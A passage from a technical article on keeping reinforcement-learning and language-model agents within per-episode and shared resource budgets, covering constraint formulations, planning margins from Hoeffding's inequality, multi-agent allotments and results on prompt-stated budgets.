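This constraint applies to every episode, even though it is written as an average. The overrun $(C-B)^+$ is never negative, so its average can be zero only if it is zero with probability one. Episodes under budget count as zero and cannot offset those over budget. Written exactly, the constraint is the same almost-sure limit that Sauté pursues, but the training method differs. The penalty grows with the size of the overrun, a Lagrange multiplier sets the penalty's weight, and the agent learns to predict the whole distribution of its future resource use. Training also tolerates a tiny expected overrun, because with no tolerance the multiplier could rise but never fall.

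A task called CarGoal1, in which a simulated car drives to a series of goals, shows what the change does. Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained versions that differ in what they limit, and in whether they saw one budget or many during training. Each result covers 5 training runs with 1,000 test episodes each:

| What training limits | Budgets in training | Mean cost | Episodes above 25 | Mean cost of those episodes | Reward |
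|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | One | 21.1 | 32.6 per cent | 53.6 | 36.8 |
| Mean cost | Many | 24.4 | 36.4 per cent | 46.0 | 34.0 |
| Expected overspend | One | 2.9 | 0.7 per cent | 33.3 | 30.1 |
| Expected overspend | Many | 11.0 | 9.4 per cent | 31.4 | 33.3 |

All four versions meet an average budget of 25, but those trained on mean cost exceed it in about a third of their episodes, and those episodes use about twice the budget. All four can see their remaining budget, so seeing it doesn't explain the difference. The strictest version comes close to a per-episode limit, with 7 overruns in 1,000 episodes, but it leaves nearly nine-tenths of its budget unused and earns 18 per cent less reward than the best performer. Training on many budgets recovers much of the lost reward but also brings back many of the overruns.

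UCP also uses newer learning techniques that would help any method, so a direct comparison with Sauté doesn't measure only the effect of the constraint. The versions in the table share those techniques, so comparing them isolates that effect better.

An agent that can see its remaining budget will not necessarily spread its use sensibly over an episode. Moghimi and Ávila Pires also observed that in the speed-limited tasks, agents tended to use up their budget early by moving too fast, then behaved carefully for the rest of the episode. In some of these tasks, a larger budget lowered the reward, perhaps because the sudden change made the robots unstable.

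They also set separate budgets for three kinds of cost in one driving task: entering hazards, touching vases and knocking vases into motion. With a limit of 15 on each, the car earned slightly more reward (14.2 against 12.5) and had a lower total cost than with a single budget of 25. Loosening one limit mostly raised the kind of cost it applied to. An organisation with separate budgets for tokens and paid searches would also want loosening one budget to mainly affect use of that resource.

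### Forbidding actions that could overspend

A penalty makes overspending unattractive, whereas an anytime constraint removes the actions that could cause it. McMahan and Zhu's rule is simple to state. An agent that has spent $\bar c$ may take action $a$ only if

$$\bar c + c_{\max}(s,a) \le B,$$

where $c_{\max}(s,a)$ is the most that the action could cost. Software gateways apply the same test when they reserve the greatest possible cost of a call before letting it start.

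Suppose that an agent has 10 dollars and three steps. At each step it can choose one of these actions:

| Action | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Deep search | 2 or 6 dollars, equally likely | 5 |
| Quick search | 3 dollars | 3 |
| Wait | Nothing | 0 |

We find the best plan by working backwards. At the last step, the agent can earn a reward of 5 if it has at least 6 dollars left, 3 if it has at least 3 dollars, and otherwise nothing.

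At the second step, an agent with 8 dollars left should choose the deep search. It earns 5 and leaves either 6 dollars or 2, for a total value of $5 + \tfrac12 \times 5 + \tfrac12 \times 0 = 7.5$. A quick search would give a total value of only 6. With 4 dollars left, the rule forbids the deep search because it could cost 6 dollars, even though its average cost is exactly 4. The agent can make one quick search, now or at the last step, so its position is worth 3.

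At the first step, a deep search leaves 8 dollars or 4 and is worth

$$5 + \tfrac12 \times 7.5 + \tfrac12 \times 3 = 10.25.$$

Starting with a quick search is worth 9.5 and waiting is worth 9, so the agent begins with a deep search. If that costs 6 dollars, it makes one quick search, for a total of 9 dollars. If it costs 2 dollars, the agent makes a second deep search, and a third if the second also costs 2. The possible totals are 6, 8, 9 and 10 dollars, so the agent never exceeds the budget.

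An average budget of 10 dollars would allow a higher reward. The agent could make two deep searches in every episode and a third in half of them, for an average cost of 10 dollars and an average reward of 12.5. It would then exceed 10 dollars in 37.5 per cent of episodes, and the most expensive would cost 18 dollars. In this example, keeping every episode within 10 dollars lowers the reward by 2.25 units per episode, or 18 per cent.

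The rule as stated checks only one step ahead. That is enough if the agent can always stop for free, but ending a task can have its own cost, as it does in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*. If writing up the answer cost 1 dollar, the agent in the example could spend all 10 dollars and have nothing left for the answer. McMahan and Zhu's planning method gives such dead ends a value of minus infinity, so the backward calculation avoids them.

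The system has to check the budget before each action. Cutting an episode off after it overspends is not equivalent, because, as McMahan and Zhu point out, the agent keeps what it earned before the overrun, which encourages it to take one last expensive action. With 3 dollars left, a deep search would be worth starting, since at worst it would end an episode that was nearly over anyway.

The rule also needs a correct maximum cost for each action. If an action's cost has no upper bound, the rule forbids that action, and if the stated maximum is too low, the guarantee fails. McMahan and Zhu extend their method to agents that do not know the probabilities and must learn them, but learning a compliant policy without ever overspending during training remains an open problem.

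### Why the best plan is hard to find

Checking the rule takes one addition and one comparison. Finding the best plan under the rule is harder, because the value of the agent's position depends on how much it has spent, so the planner has to consider every total that could arise. The three-step example has four possible totals after one step and eight after two.

The knapsack problem, on which McMahan and Zhu's proof of NP-hardness rests, shows how fast the work grows. Suppose that an agent with 10 dollars will receive three offers in a known order, and can accept or refuse each:

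| Offer | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6 dollars | 8 |
| Second | 5 dollars | 6 |
| Third | 5 dollars | 6 |

The first offer gives the most reward per dollar, but accepting it leaves 4 dollars, too little for either of the others, so the total reward is 8. Refusing it and taking the other two earns 12. Whether to accept the first offer therefore depends on all the later ones, and there may be no faster way to decide than comparing combinations of offers. Each extra offer doubles the number of combinations, so 15 offers have 32,768 and 40 have about a trillion. In McMahan and Zhu's tests, finding an exact solution took about a minute with 15 steps.

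With two budgets, even complying can be NP-hard, and the proof uses a different problem. Suppose each step uses a fixed amount of a resource, the agent must count that amount against one of two budgets, and each budget equals exactly half of the total. The agent can stay within both budgets only if it can split the list of amounts into two groups with equal sums, which is another classic hard problem. The proof depends on the agent being unable to avoid using the resource, because an agent that may stop without using any can always comply by doing nothing.

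The difficulty depends on costs being finely graded. If every cost is a whole number of cents, an agent with 10 dollars can have spent only 1,001 different amounts, and a planner can go through them all. McMahan and Zhu prove that an exact solution is practical whenever costs need few digits. Money and tokens come in whole units, so the number of possible totals is probably not the main obstacle for language-model agents. The state also includes the conversation so far, which can take far more forms than any planner could list.

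With finely graded prices, a small permitted overspend restores tractability. The planner rounds each cost down to a multiple of some unit, so that many totals become one. For an episode of $H$ steps and a permitted overspend of a fraction $\epsilon$ of the budget, the unit is

$$\ell = \frac{\epsilon B}{H}.$$

With a budget of 10 dollars, 50 steps and a permitted overspend of 10 per cent, the rounding unit is 2 cents. Rounding therefore understates spending by less than 2 cents per step, or less than 1 dollar per episode. The agent earns at least as much as the best plan for a 10-dollar budget and never spends more than 11 dollars. Computing time grows only polynomially with the number of steps, provided that no single action costs vastly more than the budget. In McMahan and Zhu's tests, problems with 100 steps took about 2 seconds at $\epsilon = 0.1$, and less than a thousandth of a second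 when the agent could spend up to twice its budget.

An organisation that cannot spend more than 10 dollars can plan with a budget of $10/1.1$, or about 9.09 dollars, so that the rounding error still fits within the original 10. This safety margin works because the error has a known maximum, while overruns under an average budget have no such maximum. But the plan is only guaranteed to match the best one for 9.09 dollars. If the one useful action costs exactly 10 dollars, the agent can no longer afford it and earns nothing. On randomly generated problems, the strict plan earned nearly as much as the one that could overspend, even in the worst trials.

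### A running balance for agents that do not stop

Some agents have no natural end to their episodes, such as one that watches a network around the clock. The usual limit for them is a long-run average of $b$ per step, and a fixed remaining budget makes no sense because it would run out. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, add a running balance to the state instead:

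$$y_{t+1} = y_t + c(s_t,a_t) - b, \qquad y_1 = 0.$$

A positive balance means that the agent has used more than its allowance so far, and a negative one means that it has some in hand. The agent's reward then changes with the balance:

$$\tilde r_t = r(s_t,a_t) + \Phi(y_t) - \Phi(y_{t+1}).$$

The function $\Phi$ measures how serious an overspend is:

$$\Phi(y) = \begin{cases} 0, & y \le 0 \\ \Lambda y^2/(2W), & 0 < y \le W \\ \Lambda (y - W/2), & y > W. \end{cases}$$

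Its slope is in effect the penalty for one more unit of cost. The penalty is zero while the agent is within its allowance, rises steadily with the overspend, and levels off at $\Lambda$ once the overspend reaches $W$. Yu and colleagues set $W = \sqrt{T}$ for a run of $T$ steps, so in a run of 32,000 steps the penalty reaches its maximum at an overspend of about 179 units. Unlike LACONIC's penalty, which is adjusted using batches of training answers and is dropped after training, this one depends on what the agent has actually spent and applies for as long as the agent runs.

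The maximum price is the main difference from Sauté, whose ideal penalty is infinite. An agent can recover from a temporary overspend by using less later, so a bounded price is enough to steer it back. Bounded rewards are also much easier to learn from. When the adjusted rewards are added up over the whole run, all the intermediate values of $\Phi$ cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \tilde r_t = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t) - \Phi(y_{T+1}).$$

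The agent therefore maximises its total reward minus a charge for its final overspend.

Yu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the total overspend at the end of the run is at most of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. The shortfall in reward compared with the best policy has a bound of the same order. The result applies to what the agent used in that one run, including while it was learning, rather than to an expectation over many runs. If the run is four times as long, the bound on total overspend roughly doubles and the bound on overspend per step roughly halves.

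However, the bound has large constants, and it also grows with the number of actions and the square of the number of states. With ten states and two actions, that factor is 200, and $200\sqrt{T}$ is smaller than $T$ only for runs of more than 40,000 steps. In shorter runs the bound exceeds the greatest possible overspend, because Yu and colleagues scale costs so that no step can add more than one unit of overspend. They also assume that the agent knows the cost of every action in advance, that some policy stays below the limit by a known margin, and that no early mistake can trap the agent permanently.

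Their experiment used a small artificial problem, with ten runs of 32,000 steps. The overspend grew more slowly than the length of the run, and ended lower than with the team's earlier method, which adjusts a Lagrange multiplier. Two other published methods overspent at a constant rate.

A bound on the running total does not set a separate limit for each task. An agent that has used 500 units less than its allowance incurs no penalty for the next 500 units above it, and it may use them all on one task. If an agent handles one request after another, the running balance limits total use across the requests, but each request would still need its own limit.

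## Many agents, one shared budget: the Delft planning experiments

A running balance limits what one agent uses over time. An organisation with many agents usually pays one bill for all of them, so it also needs to limit their total use. Researchers at Delft University of Technology studied how to plan under a shared budget when the agents cannot consult one another while they run. De Nijs, Walraven and colleagues (2017), in *Bounding the Probability of Resource Constraint Violations in Multi-Agent MDPs*, give each agent its own states, actions, rewards and costs, so the agents affect one another only through the shared limit.

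A planner gives every agent a policy before the run starts, and each agent then sees only its own state. De Nijs and colleagues had in mind electricity grids, where decisions come too fast for agents to negotiate, and rescue operations, where communication can fail. A fleet of language-model agents can normally draw on a common account through a gateway, but the organisation can still use a plan made in advance to work out how large the account should be and how often it is likely to run out.

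Planning for all the agents as one system is impractical because each added agent multiplies the number of joint states. If each agent has 10 states, three agents have 1,000 joint states and twenty have $10^{20}$. The planner therefore has to split the problem into one part per agent, by dividing either the resource or its expected use.

### Fixed allotments against a common pool

A fixed allotment gives each agent a share that it may never exceed. If the shares add up to no more than the fleet's limit, the fleet cannot exceed that limit. A cap of 100 calls on each of 1,000 episodes is a fixed allotment with equal shares.

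Fixed allotments waste nothing when each episode's use is known in advance. In the earlier example with a 50-call policy and a 250-call policy, the organisation could pick exactly 250 of the 1,000 episodes at random, give each of them 250 calls, and give each of the other 750 episodes 50 calls. The fleet would then use 100,000 calls in every run and still complete 67.5 per cent of its tasks.

The waste appears when the need for resources depends on chance. Suppose every agent makes 50 calls and then has a 25 per cent chance of finding that its task needs 200 more. On average, the fleet still needs 100,000 calls. But if the planner must choose in advance which 250 episodes get the extra calls, only about 62 of those will need them. About 37,500 calls go unused, while about 187 other episodes run out of calls before finishing. A common pool would leave the extra calls for the episodes that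 turn out to need them.

De Nijs and colleagues built an extreme case of this problem and called it the lottery. There are $n$ agents and one prize. Each agent independently has a $1/n$ chance of reaching a winning state, from which it can claim the prize for a reward of 1. On average there is one winner, but there may be none or several.

With fixed allotments, the planner must give the right to claim to one agent before the draw. That agent wins with probability $1/n$, so the expected reward is $1/n$. A plan that meets the limit only in expectation lets every winner claim. The average number of claims is exactly 1, and so is the expected reward, but several agents may claim at once. De Nijs (2019), in *Resource-constrained Multi-agent Markov Decision Processes*, gives the probability of more than one claim as

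$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^{n} - \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^{n-1},$$

which approaches $1 - 2/e$, or about 26 per cent, as $n$ grows. The subtracted terms are the probabilities of no winner and of exactly one.

| Plan | Expected reward, 10 agents | Expected reward, 100 agents | Chance of more than one claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed allotment | 0.10 | 0.01 | None |
| Limit met in expectation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 26 per cent |
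| Prize awarded after the draw | 0.65 | 0.63 | None |

The last row, which needs communication during the run, shows how much of the expectation plan's reward is real. With one prize, no method can earn more than 0.63 on average in a large fleet. The expectation plan scores 1.00 because the model counts a reward for every winner, including those who claim a prize that has already gone. Counting every reward is reasonable for a road that carries more traffic than intended. But if calls fail once a prepaid account is empty, the fleet earns less than the plan predicts.

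Language-model teams face the same choice. In *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026), three agents with different roles shared a limit of 20 commands. Without enforcement, teams exceeded the limit in all five runs of one task, and in four of five when shown the live count. A central ledger that refused the 21st command prevented every overrun, and so did a fixed quota for each role. Quotas need no central count while the team works, but one role cannot use another's leftover commands. Five runs per arrangement are too few to measure how much this reduces the work done.

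### Planning the fleet's average

To meet a shared limit in expectation, the planner can use the linear program for a single agent's average budget, with one set of variables per agent and one constraint on the sum. For large fleets, de Nijs and colleagues use column generation, which works through prices:

1. The planner sets a price $\lambda$ on each unit of the resource.
2. Each agent separately finds the policy with the highest expected reward minus $\lambda$ times expected cost.
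3. The planner adds these policies to a list and finds the mixture of listed policies that gives the fleet the highest reward within the limit.
4. That calculation yields a new price, and the steps repeat until no new policy would improve the result.

Each agent then draws one policy from its mixture before the run and keeps to it. The agents can calculate in parallel without knowing about each other, because the price is all they need to know about the shared limit. In a later survey, De Nijs, Walraven and colleagues (2021) discuss a version for agents that cannot observe their full state, and note that drawing a whole policy at the start may make resource use vary more than randomising at each step.

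De Nijs and colleagues also discard old policies that the current mixture does not use, because the list would otherwise grow long enough to slow the mixing step. They prove that the method still reaches the optimum if the planner discards policies only after the best mixture has strictly improved.

### A margin from Hoeffding's inequality

The plan so far puts the fleet's expected use at the limit, so actual use will often exceed it. De Nijs and colleagues therefore plan for a lower limit. They calculate it with Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only each agent's greatest possible use.

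Let $X_i$ be the amount that agent $i$ uses, with $0 \le X_i \le m_i$, and let $S$ be the fleet's total. Markov's inequality, applied to the positive quantity $e^{u(S - \mathbb{E}[S])}$ for any $u > 0$, gives

$$\mathbb{P}(S - \mathbb{E}[S] \ge t) \;\le\; e^{-ut}\,\mathbb{E}\left[e^{u(S-\mathbb{E}[S])}\right] \;=\; e^{-ut}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\left[e^{u(X_i-\mathbb{E}[X_i])}\right].$$

The last step replaces the average of a product with a product of averages, which is valid when the agents are independent. Hoeffding proved in 1963 that each factor is at most $e^{u^2 m_i^2/8}$. The bound is then $\exp(-ut + u^2\sum m_i^2/8)$, and it is smallest at $u = 4t/\sum m_i^2$:

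$$\mathbb{P}(S - \mathbb{E}[S] \ge t) \;\le\; \exp\left(\frac{-2t^2}{\sum_{i} m_i^2}\right).$$

An organisation that tolerates an overrun with probability $\alpha$ sets the right-hand side equal to $\alpha$ and solves for $t$. The result is the margin, and the planner uses the reduced limit $L^*$ in place of $L$:

$$L^* = L - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i^2}.$$

If the fleet's expected use is at most $L^*$, its actual use exceeds $L$ with probability at most $\alpha$.

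The 2017 paper prints $\sum m_i$ in this formula where it should have $\sum m_i^2$. The two are equal when every agent's maximum is 1, as in the lottery. De Nijs's thesis, published two years later, has the squares. The error is serious for agents that can use thousands of units. With 1,000 episodes of up to 5,000 calls and a tolerance of 5 per cent, the unsquared formula gives a margin of about 2,740 calls. Suppose 0.95 per cent of episodes loop and use 5,000 calls, while the rest use 50. Expected use is about 97,000 calls, so according to the unsquared formula the fleet would exceed a limit of 100,000 in at most 5 per cent of runs. It would actually exceed it in about 35 per cent.

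The correct margin for that fleet is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2}\times 1{,}000 \times 5{,}000^2} \approx 193{,}500 \text{ calls},$$

nearly twice the whole budget. The reduced limit is negative, so no plan can satisfy it. Capping episodes changes this, because the margin is proportional to the most that one episode can use:

| Greatest use per episode | Margin | Highest mean the plan may have |
|---|---|---|
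| 5,000 calls | 193,500 calls | No plan fits |
| 1,000 calls | 38,700 calls | 61.3 calls per episode |
| 250 calls | 9,680 calls | 90.3 calls per episode |
| 200 calls | 7,740 calls | 92.3 calls per episode |

With a cap of 200 calls per episode, the fleet in the worked example averages 51.5 calls, far below the permitted 92.3. A per-episode budget therefore lets the organisation plan the fleet's budget. The cap can also be higher than the equal share of 100 calls, if the organisation gives up the certainty of staying within the total. If episodes are independent and the planned mean is at most 83 calls, a cap of 200 keeps the chance of exceeding 100,000 calls in total to at most one in a million.

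Fleet size matters too. If every agent has the same maximum $m$, the margin per agent is

$$m\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}},$$

which halves each time the fleet becomes four times as large. Episodes of up to 5,000 calls would become plannable at a budget of 100 calls each once there were about 3,750 of them, though at that size almost all of the budget would go into the margin. With a million episodes the margin falls to about 6 calls each.

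Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it has to hold for every distribution with the given maxima. A fleet of 1,000 episodes in which 0.6 per cent looped would stay within 100,000 calls in about 96 per cent of runs, even with no cap. But the planner would need the whole distribution of use to calculate that figure, and only the maximum to apply the inequality.

### What the tests found

De Nijs and colleagues compared these plans on the lottery and three more realistic problems. In one, heaters share a limited power supply and have to keep buildings near a set temperature. In another, Mars rovers share the tools they need to move safely and complete research tasks.

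The largest test was an advertising problem with 1,000 potential customers. Each customer was an "agent" with 15 states, such as searching for a product or leaning towards a competitor. At each of 50 steps, the advertiser chose one of five spending levels for each customer, with all the money coming from one budget. Column generation found a plan in less than a second. When the plan kept only expected spending within the budget, actual spending exceeded it about half the time.

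This is roughly what one should expect. If more spending brings more sales, the best plan sets the mean total cost exactly at the limit, and the sum of many independent costs exceeds its mean about half the time. Similarly, if each of 1,000 episodes independently uses the 250-call policy with 25 per cent probability and the 50-call policy otherwise, the total exceeds 100,000 calls in about 48 per cent of runs.

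Planning with Hoeffding's margin kept overruns rare, but it was very conservative in the advertising problem, where a customer can cost far more than the average. In the heater problem, overruns were about ten times rarer than the 5 per cent allowed. The margin is unusable in the lottery because, at a tolerance of 5 per cent, it comes to $1.22\sqrt{n}$ prizes, and only one prize is available.

To recover some of the lost reward, de Nijs and colleagues relax the margin by simulation. The planner first makes a plan for the reduced limit, simulates many runs and records the totals. From these it estimates how far the limit could rise before a fraction $\alpha$ of the runs exceeded the real one. It raises the planning limit part of the way, makes a new plan and simulates again, because a higher limit can change the agents' policies and hence the spread of totals. It stops when the simulated overruns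 match the tolerance. (The printed formula for each step adds the old limit to the estimated one and divides by a constant between 3 and 100. That would usually lower the limit, so the constant presumably divides the distance between the two.)

When the fleet mixes the 50-call and 250-call policies, a smaller margin lets it complete more tasks. With a tolerance of 5 per cent, Hoeffding's margin lets about 20 per cent of episodes use the 250-call policy, and the fleet completes 66.0 per cent of its tasks. A margin calculated from the exact distribution would raise the share of 250-call episodes to about 22.8 per cent and completion to 66.8 per cent. With no margin, completion would be 67.5 per cent.

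In the tests, the relaxed plans came close to the plans with no margin when the fleet was large:

- In the advertising problem, relaxation cost very little expected reward and greatly reduced the overruns.
- With enough rovers, the reward was not significantly below that of the expectation plan, and overruns were about a hundred times rarer.
- In the lottery, the expected reward stayed constant as the number of agents grew, while that of fixed allotments fell as $1/n$.

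The constant in the lottery is low, however, because De Nijs and colleagues set a tolerance of 0.5 per cent. For two claims to be that rare in a large fleet, the average number of claims must be only about 0.10. A fixed allotment earns as much as a plan that permits overruns when there are ten agents, earns more when there are fewer, and never breaks the limit. De Nijs similarly concludes from the other problems that small fleets gain nothing from plans that permit overruns unless the organisation accepts a high risk.

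Good fixed allotments were also slow to find. The two existing methods ran for more than an hour on the heating problem with only four agents. De Nijs's thesis adds a faster approximate method, which starts with no allotments and repeatedly gives the next unit to whichever agent gains most from it. It solved the largest heating problems in a few seconds.

As De Nijs, Walraven and colleagues (2021) point out, the relaxation also loses the strict guarantee that overruns stay within the tolerance, because it relies on estimated overrun rates. The estimates require more simulated runs when the tolerance is small. At 0.5 per cent, a planner needs 2,000 runs to see ten overruns on average, and at one in a million it needs ten million.

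Gautier, Lacerda and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Unit Auctions for Allocating Chance-Constrained Resources*, tested the method again on small fleets. With two rovers and a tolerance of 5 per cent, the reduced limit was at most a tenth of the real limit, and it stayed far below the real limit even after it was relaxed. Plans that met the limit on average exceeded it in 25 to 50 per cent of runs.

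Their alternative lies between an allotment and a pool. Each agent offers a list of bids, and each bid states an amount of the resource, the expected reward from having it, and the probability $\varepsilon_i$ that the agent will exceed it anyway. An auctioneer accepts one bid per agent so that the amounts fit within the limit and

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - \varepsilon_i) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

The left side is the probability that no agent exceeds its amount, in which case the total stays within the limit. Giving each agent its own amount earned more than the Delft method with a few rovers. With 1,000 advertising customers, the relaxed Delft plans earned more but took much longer to compute. They earned more partly because, under the formula, 1,000 equal agents sharing a tolerance of 5 per cent may each exceed their amount only about once in 19,500 runs, so each needs an amount close to its worst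 case. Hoeffding's margin lets one agent's low use offset another's high use, which works better as the fleet grows.

### When agents are not independent

All of these guarantees require the agents' resource use to be independent. The proof of Hoeffding's inequality uses independence to replace the average of a product with the product of the averages. Without independence, the margin can be far too small.

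Suppose that every episode has a cap of 200 calls and normally uses 50, but that with probability $p$ a shared fault makes all 1,000 episodes use 200. The mean is $50 + 150p$ calls per episode, which stays below the permitted 92.3 for any $p$ up to 28 per cent. At 28 per cent, the plan passes the test for a 5 per cent tolerance, yet the fleet uses 200,000 calls, twice its budget, in 28 per cent of runs. As in the worked fleet, adding agents does not help, and only the cap limits how far the fleet can exceed its budget.

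Simulation does not solve this problem if the planner simulates each agent separately. The planner then treats the agents as independent, so its totals never include the effect of a shared fault. The auction formula has the same weakness because it multiplies the agents' probabilities together.

De Nijs derives the independence from the model's assumption that agents carry on during an overrun as if the resource were available, so no agent's shortage affects another. A hard shared limit breaks this independence, because one agent's spending can cause another agent's call to be refused. The margin still has a narrower use under such a limit. Until the first refusal, the agents behave exactly as they would without enforcement, so $\alpha$ also bounds the probability that a gateway that refuses only calls that would exceed the limit ever refuses one.

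The planner can allow for a shared influence if every agent can observe it. De Nijs's thesis does this for a power supply that depends on the weather. Each agent's state includes the current weather, and the plan has a separate constraint for each kind:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{fleet's use while the weather is } w\right] \le \mathbb{P}(w)\,L(w),$$

where $L(w)$ is the power available in weather $w$. In simulations with three heaters, this led to better temperatures and fewer overruns than planning for the average supply. A fleet could treat a slow or failing tool in the same way if the planner knew how often it happened. A software fault that nobody has discovered cannot go into the plan.

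Agents can also reduce overruns by communicating during the run. In a simulation of nine days of heating, agents that paused at intervals to make a new plan from their current states had far fewer overruns than agents that planned once. But de Nijs proves that replanning can lead to arbitrarily poor results when the policies do not anticipate who will receive the resource later. In *Risk-Aware Conditional Replanning for Globally Constrained Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, de Nijs and Stuckey (2020) replan only when the risk of breaking the limit becomes too high, which reduced computing time and raised the reward compared with replanning indiscriminately.

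### Limits that hold at every step

Some shared limits, such as a supplier's cap on calls per minute, apply at every moment and can't be exceeded even occasionally. Researchers call this kind of problem a weakly coupled Markov decision process, in which many separate decision processes are linked only by limits on their combined resource use. Unlike the Delft planners, a central controller normally sees every agent's state and chooses all the actions at each step, so it can choose actions that stay within the limit. The difficulty is doing this without losing much reward.

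A fleet may have a total budget as well as a limit per step. Vora, Shomorony and Ornik (2024), in *Capacity-Aware Planning and Scheduling in Budget-Constrained Multi-Agent MDPs*, consider up to 1,000 simulated robots that share a fixed number of repairs and a smaller number of technicians. They divide the robots into as many groups as there are technicians, and give each group a fixed share of the repair budget in proportion to its size. The robots in a group pool their share, and a learned policy that sees how much of it remains repairs at most one robot at a time. The policy has no action that would break the limit on simultaneous repairs, but only a penalty during training discourages it from overspending the total budget.

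For limits per step alone, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving an O(1/N) Optimality Gap in Average-Reward Weakly-Coupled MDPs*, prove how small the loss can be. With $N$ agents, the limit on each resource $k$ is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_k(s_{i,t}, a_{i,t}) \le \alpha_k \quad \text{at every step } t.$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is the permitted use per agent, not a probability. They compare their controller with the best policy for an easier problem, in which the same limit has to hold only on average over time. Because that problem is less strict, its optimum $R^{\text{rel}}$ is at least as high as anything the real fleet can earn. If $R$ is the controller's own long-run reward per agent, then

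$$R^{\text{rel}} - R = O\left(\frac{1}{N}\right).$$

Doubling the fleet therefore halves the bound on what each agent loses because the limit holds at every step instead of on average.

Earlier results for similar limits guaranteed only a loss of order $1/\sqrt{N}$, and a simple example shows where that rate comes from. Suppose that 1,000 agents share a limit of 300 calls per minute, and that each agent independently requests a call with a probability of 30 per cent each minute. The number of requests has a standard deviation of about 14.5. If the controller refuses the excess in busy minutes and cannot use the spare calls from quiet ones, it refuses about 6 calls per minute on average. With 100 times as many agents and the same allowance per agent, it would refuse about 58, so the loss per agent falls only to a tenth.

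Hong and colleagues avoid most of this loss by choosing carefully which agents adjust to the fluctuation. In the simplest case, each agent either acts or waits, and under the best average plan, agents in one state sometimes act and sometimes wait. With the right penalty per unit of resource, acting and waiting are equally good in that state, so the controller can let fewer of those agents act in a busy minute and more in a quiet one with almost no loss of reward. Random deviations in the two directions then largely cancel in the average reward. The remaining loss comes mostly from rounding, because a plan may require 12.4 agents to act and the controller can choose only a whole number.

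This works while the mix of agents' states is close to ideal. Otherwise, the controller applies the rule to the largest group of agents it can find whose mix is close to ideal. It uses the remaining budget to steer some of the other agents towards that mix, and the rest take an action that uses no resources.

The proof makes several assumptions:

- All the agents are identical, and the controller knows their transition probabilities, rewards and costs.
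- The agents' next states are independent once the controller has chosen their actions, and every state offers an action that costs nothing.
- An agent that follows the best average plan settles into the same long-run behaviour wherever it starts, without a fixed cycle (the "aperiodic unichain" condition).
- The average plan leaves enough freedom of choice to use each scarce resource fully when the mix of states shifts slightly ("non-degeneracy").
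- Small departures from the ideal mix die out under the controller's rule ("local stability").

A fleet that handles many different kinds of task does not meet the first of these. *Projection-based Lyapunov method for fully heterogeneous weakly-coupled MDPs* (2025) covers fleets in which every agent may be different, but guarantees only the $1/\sqrt{N}$ rate. For fixed-length runs with several groups of unlike agents, *Weakly-Coupled Multi-Action Restless Bandits* (2026) proves that suitable policies approach the optimum exponentially fast as the fleet grows. All these results describe how the loss shrinks, but the constant factors may be large for a fleet of ordinary size.

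None of them limits a single episode. The constraint applies to the agents' combined use at each step separately, so what an agent used earlier doesn't count. In the example with 300 calls per minute, one faulty agent could make a call every minute for 30 days, 43,200 in all, without the fleet exceeding its limit.

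## Teaching language-model agents to keep a stated budget: the Apple and Oxford comparison

The Delft planners needed a list of each agent's possible states, which nobody can write for a language-model agent because its state is a whole conversation. The simplest way to give such an agent a per-episode budget is to state the limit in its instructions. This reduces overspending but does not eliminate it.

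### Stating the limit in the prompt

*Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* reports a test on 765 tasks from StableToolBench, a set of problems that agents solve by calling online tools. Each task offered 20 tools, at random prices between 5 and 50 units per call, and had a budget of 50 units. Nothing stopped the agents from spending more. Two OpenAI models tried the tasks without any price information, and again with prices and running costs in the prompt:

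| Model and prompt | Mean cost | Tasks within 50 units | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, no prices | 102.1 | 34.5 per cent | 19.1 per cent |
| GPT-4.1 mini, prices and running cost | 43.4 | 67.2 per cent | 30.9 per cent |
| GPT-5 nano, no prices | 145.8 | 24.7 per cent | 18.1 per cent |
| GPT-5 nano, prices and running cost | 38.1 | 87.6 per cent | 48.5 per cent |

When it could see prices, GPT-4.1 mini spent an average of 43.4 units per task, under the budget of 50, but still exceeded 50 on 32.8 per cent of tasks. An operator who checked only the average would have concluded that the agent was keeping to its budget. GPT-5 nano, which reasons before it acts, went over budget less often, but it was too cautious and solved only 59 per cent of the tasks that could be solved within 50 units.

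The wording of the limit also matters. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models 500 questions and a single budget of 10,000 dollars for web searches, shared across these 500 short episodes. They varied the price of a search. One prompt stated how many searches remained. Another gave the price, the total budget and the number of searches so far, and left the model to calculate how many remained. For example, at 40 dollars a search, a model that had made 130 searches could afford 120 more.

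When the prompt stated the remaining budget, most models searched less as the price rose, but they still systematically overspent. Gemma3-27B and the instruction-tuned Qwen3-30B often overspent even at prices above 50 dollars, when the budget covered fewer than 200 of the 500 questions. When the models had to calculate the remaining budget themselves, none kept its searches in line with the budget.

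The models also used searches on the wrong questions. Wu and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict from a model's internal state whether it needed help with a question. With searches allowed on 40 per cent of the questions, the instruction-tuned Qwen3-30B scored 0.78 for factual accuracy when the classifier chose the questions and 0.74 when the model chose them. Part of that gain may come from the classifier being able to rank all 500 questions before choosing, while the model had to decide on each one as it came.

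### Training on budgets that change

In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (October 2026), Tom Lamb and colleagues at Apple and the University of Oxford tested whether training can keep agents within a budget better than instructions alone. They trained two open Qwen3.5 models, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, to work within whatever budget the prompt stated.

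Most of the tasks came from AppWorld, where an agent carries out a person's requests by writing Python code that operates simulated apps, such as a music player or a payment service. The budget could apply to any one of three resources:

- steps, where each turn of the model costs one unit, however much code it contains;
- API calls, including calls that only look up documentation;
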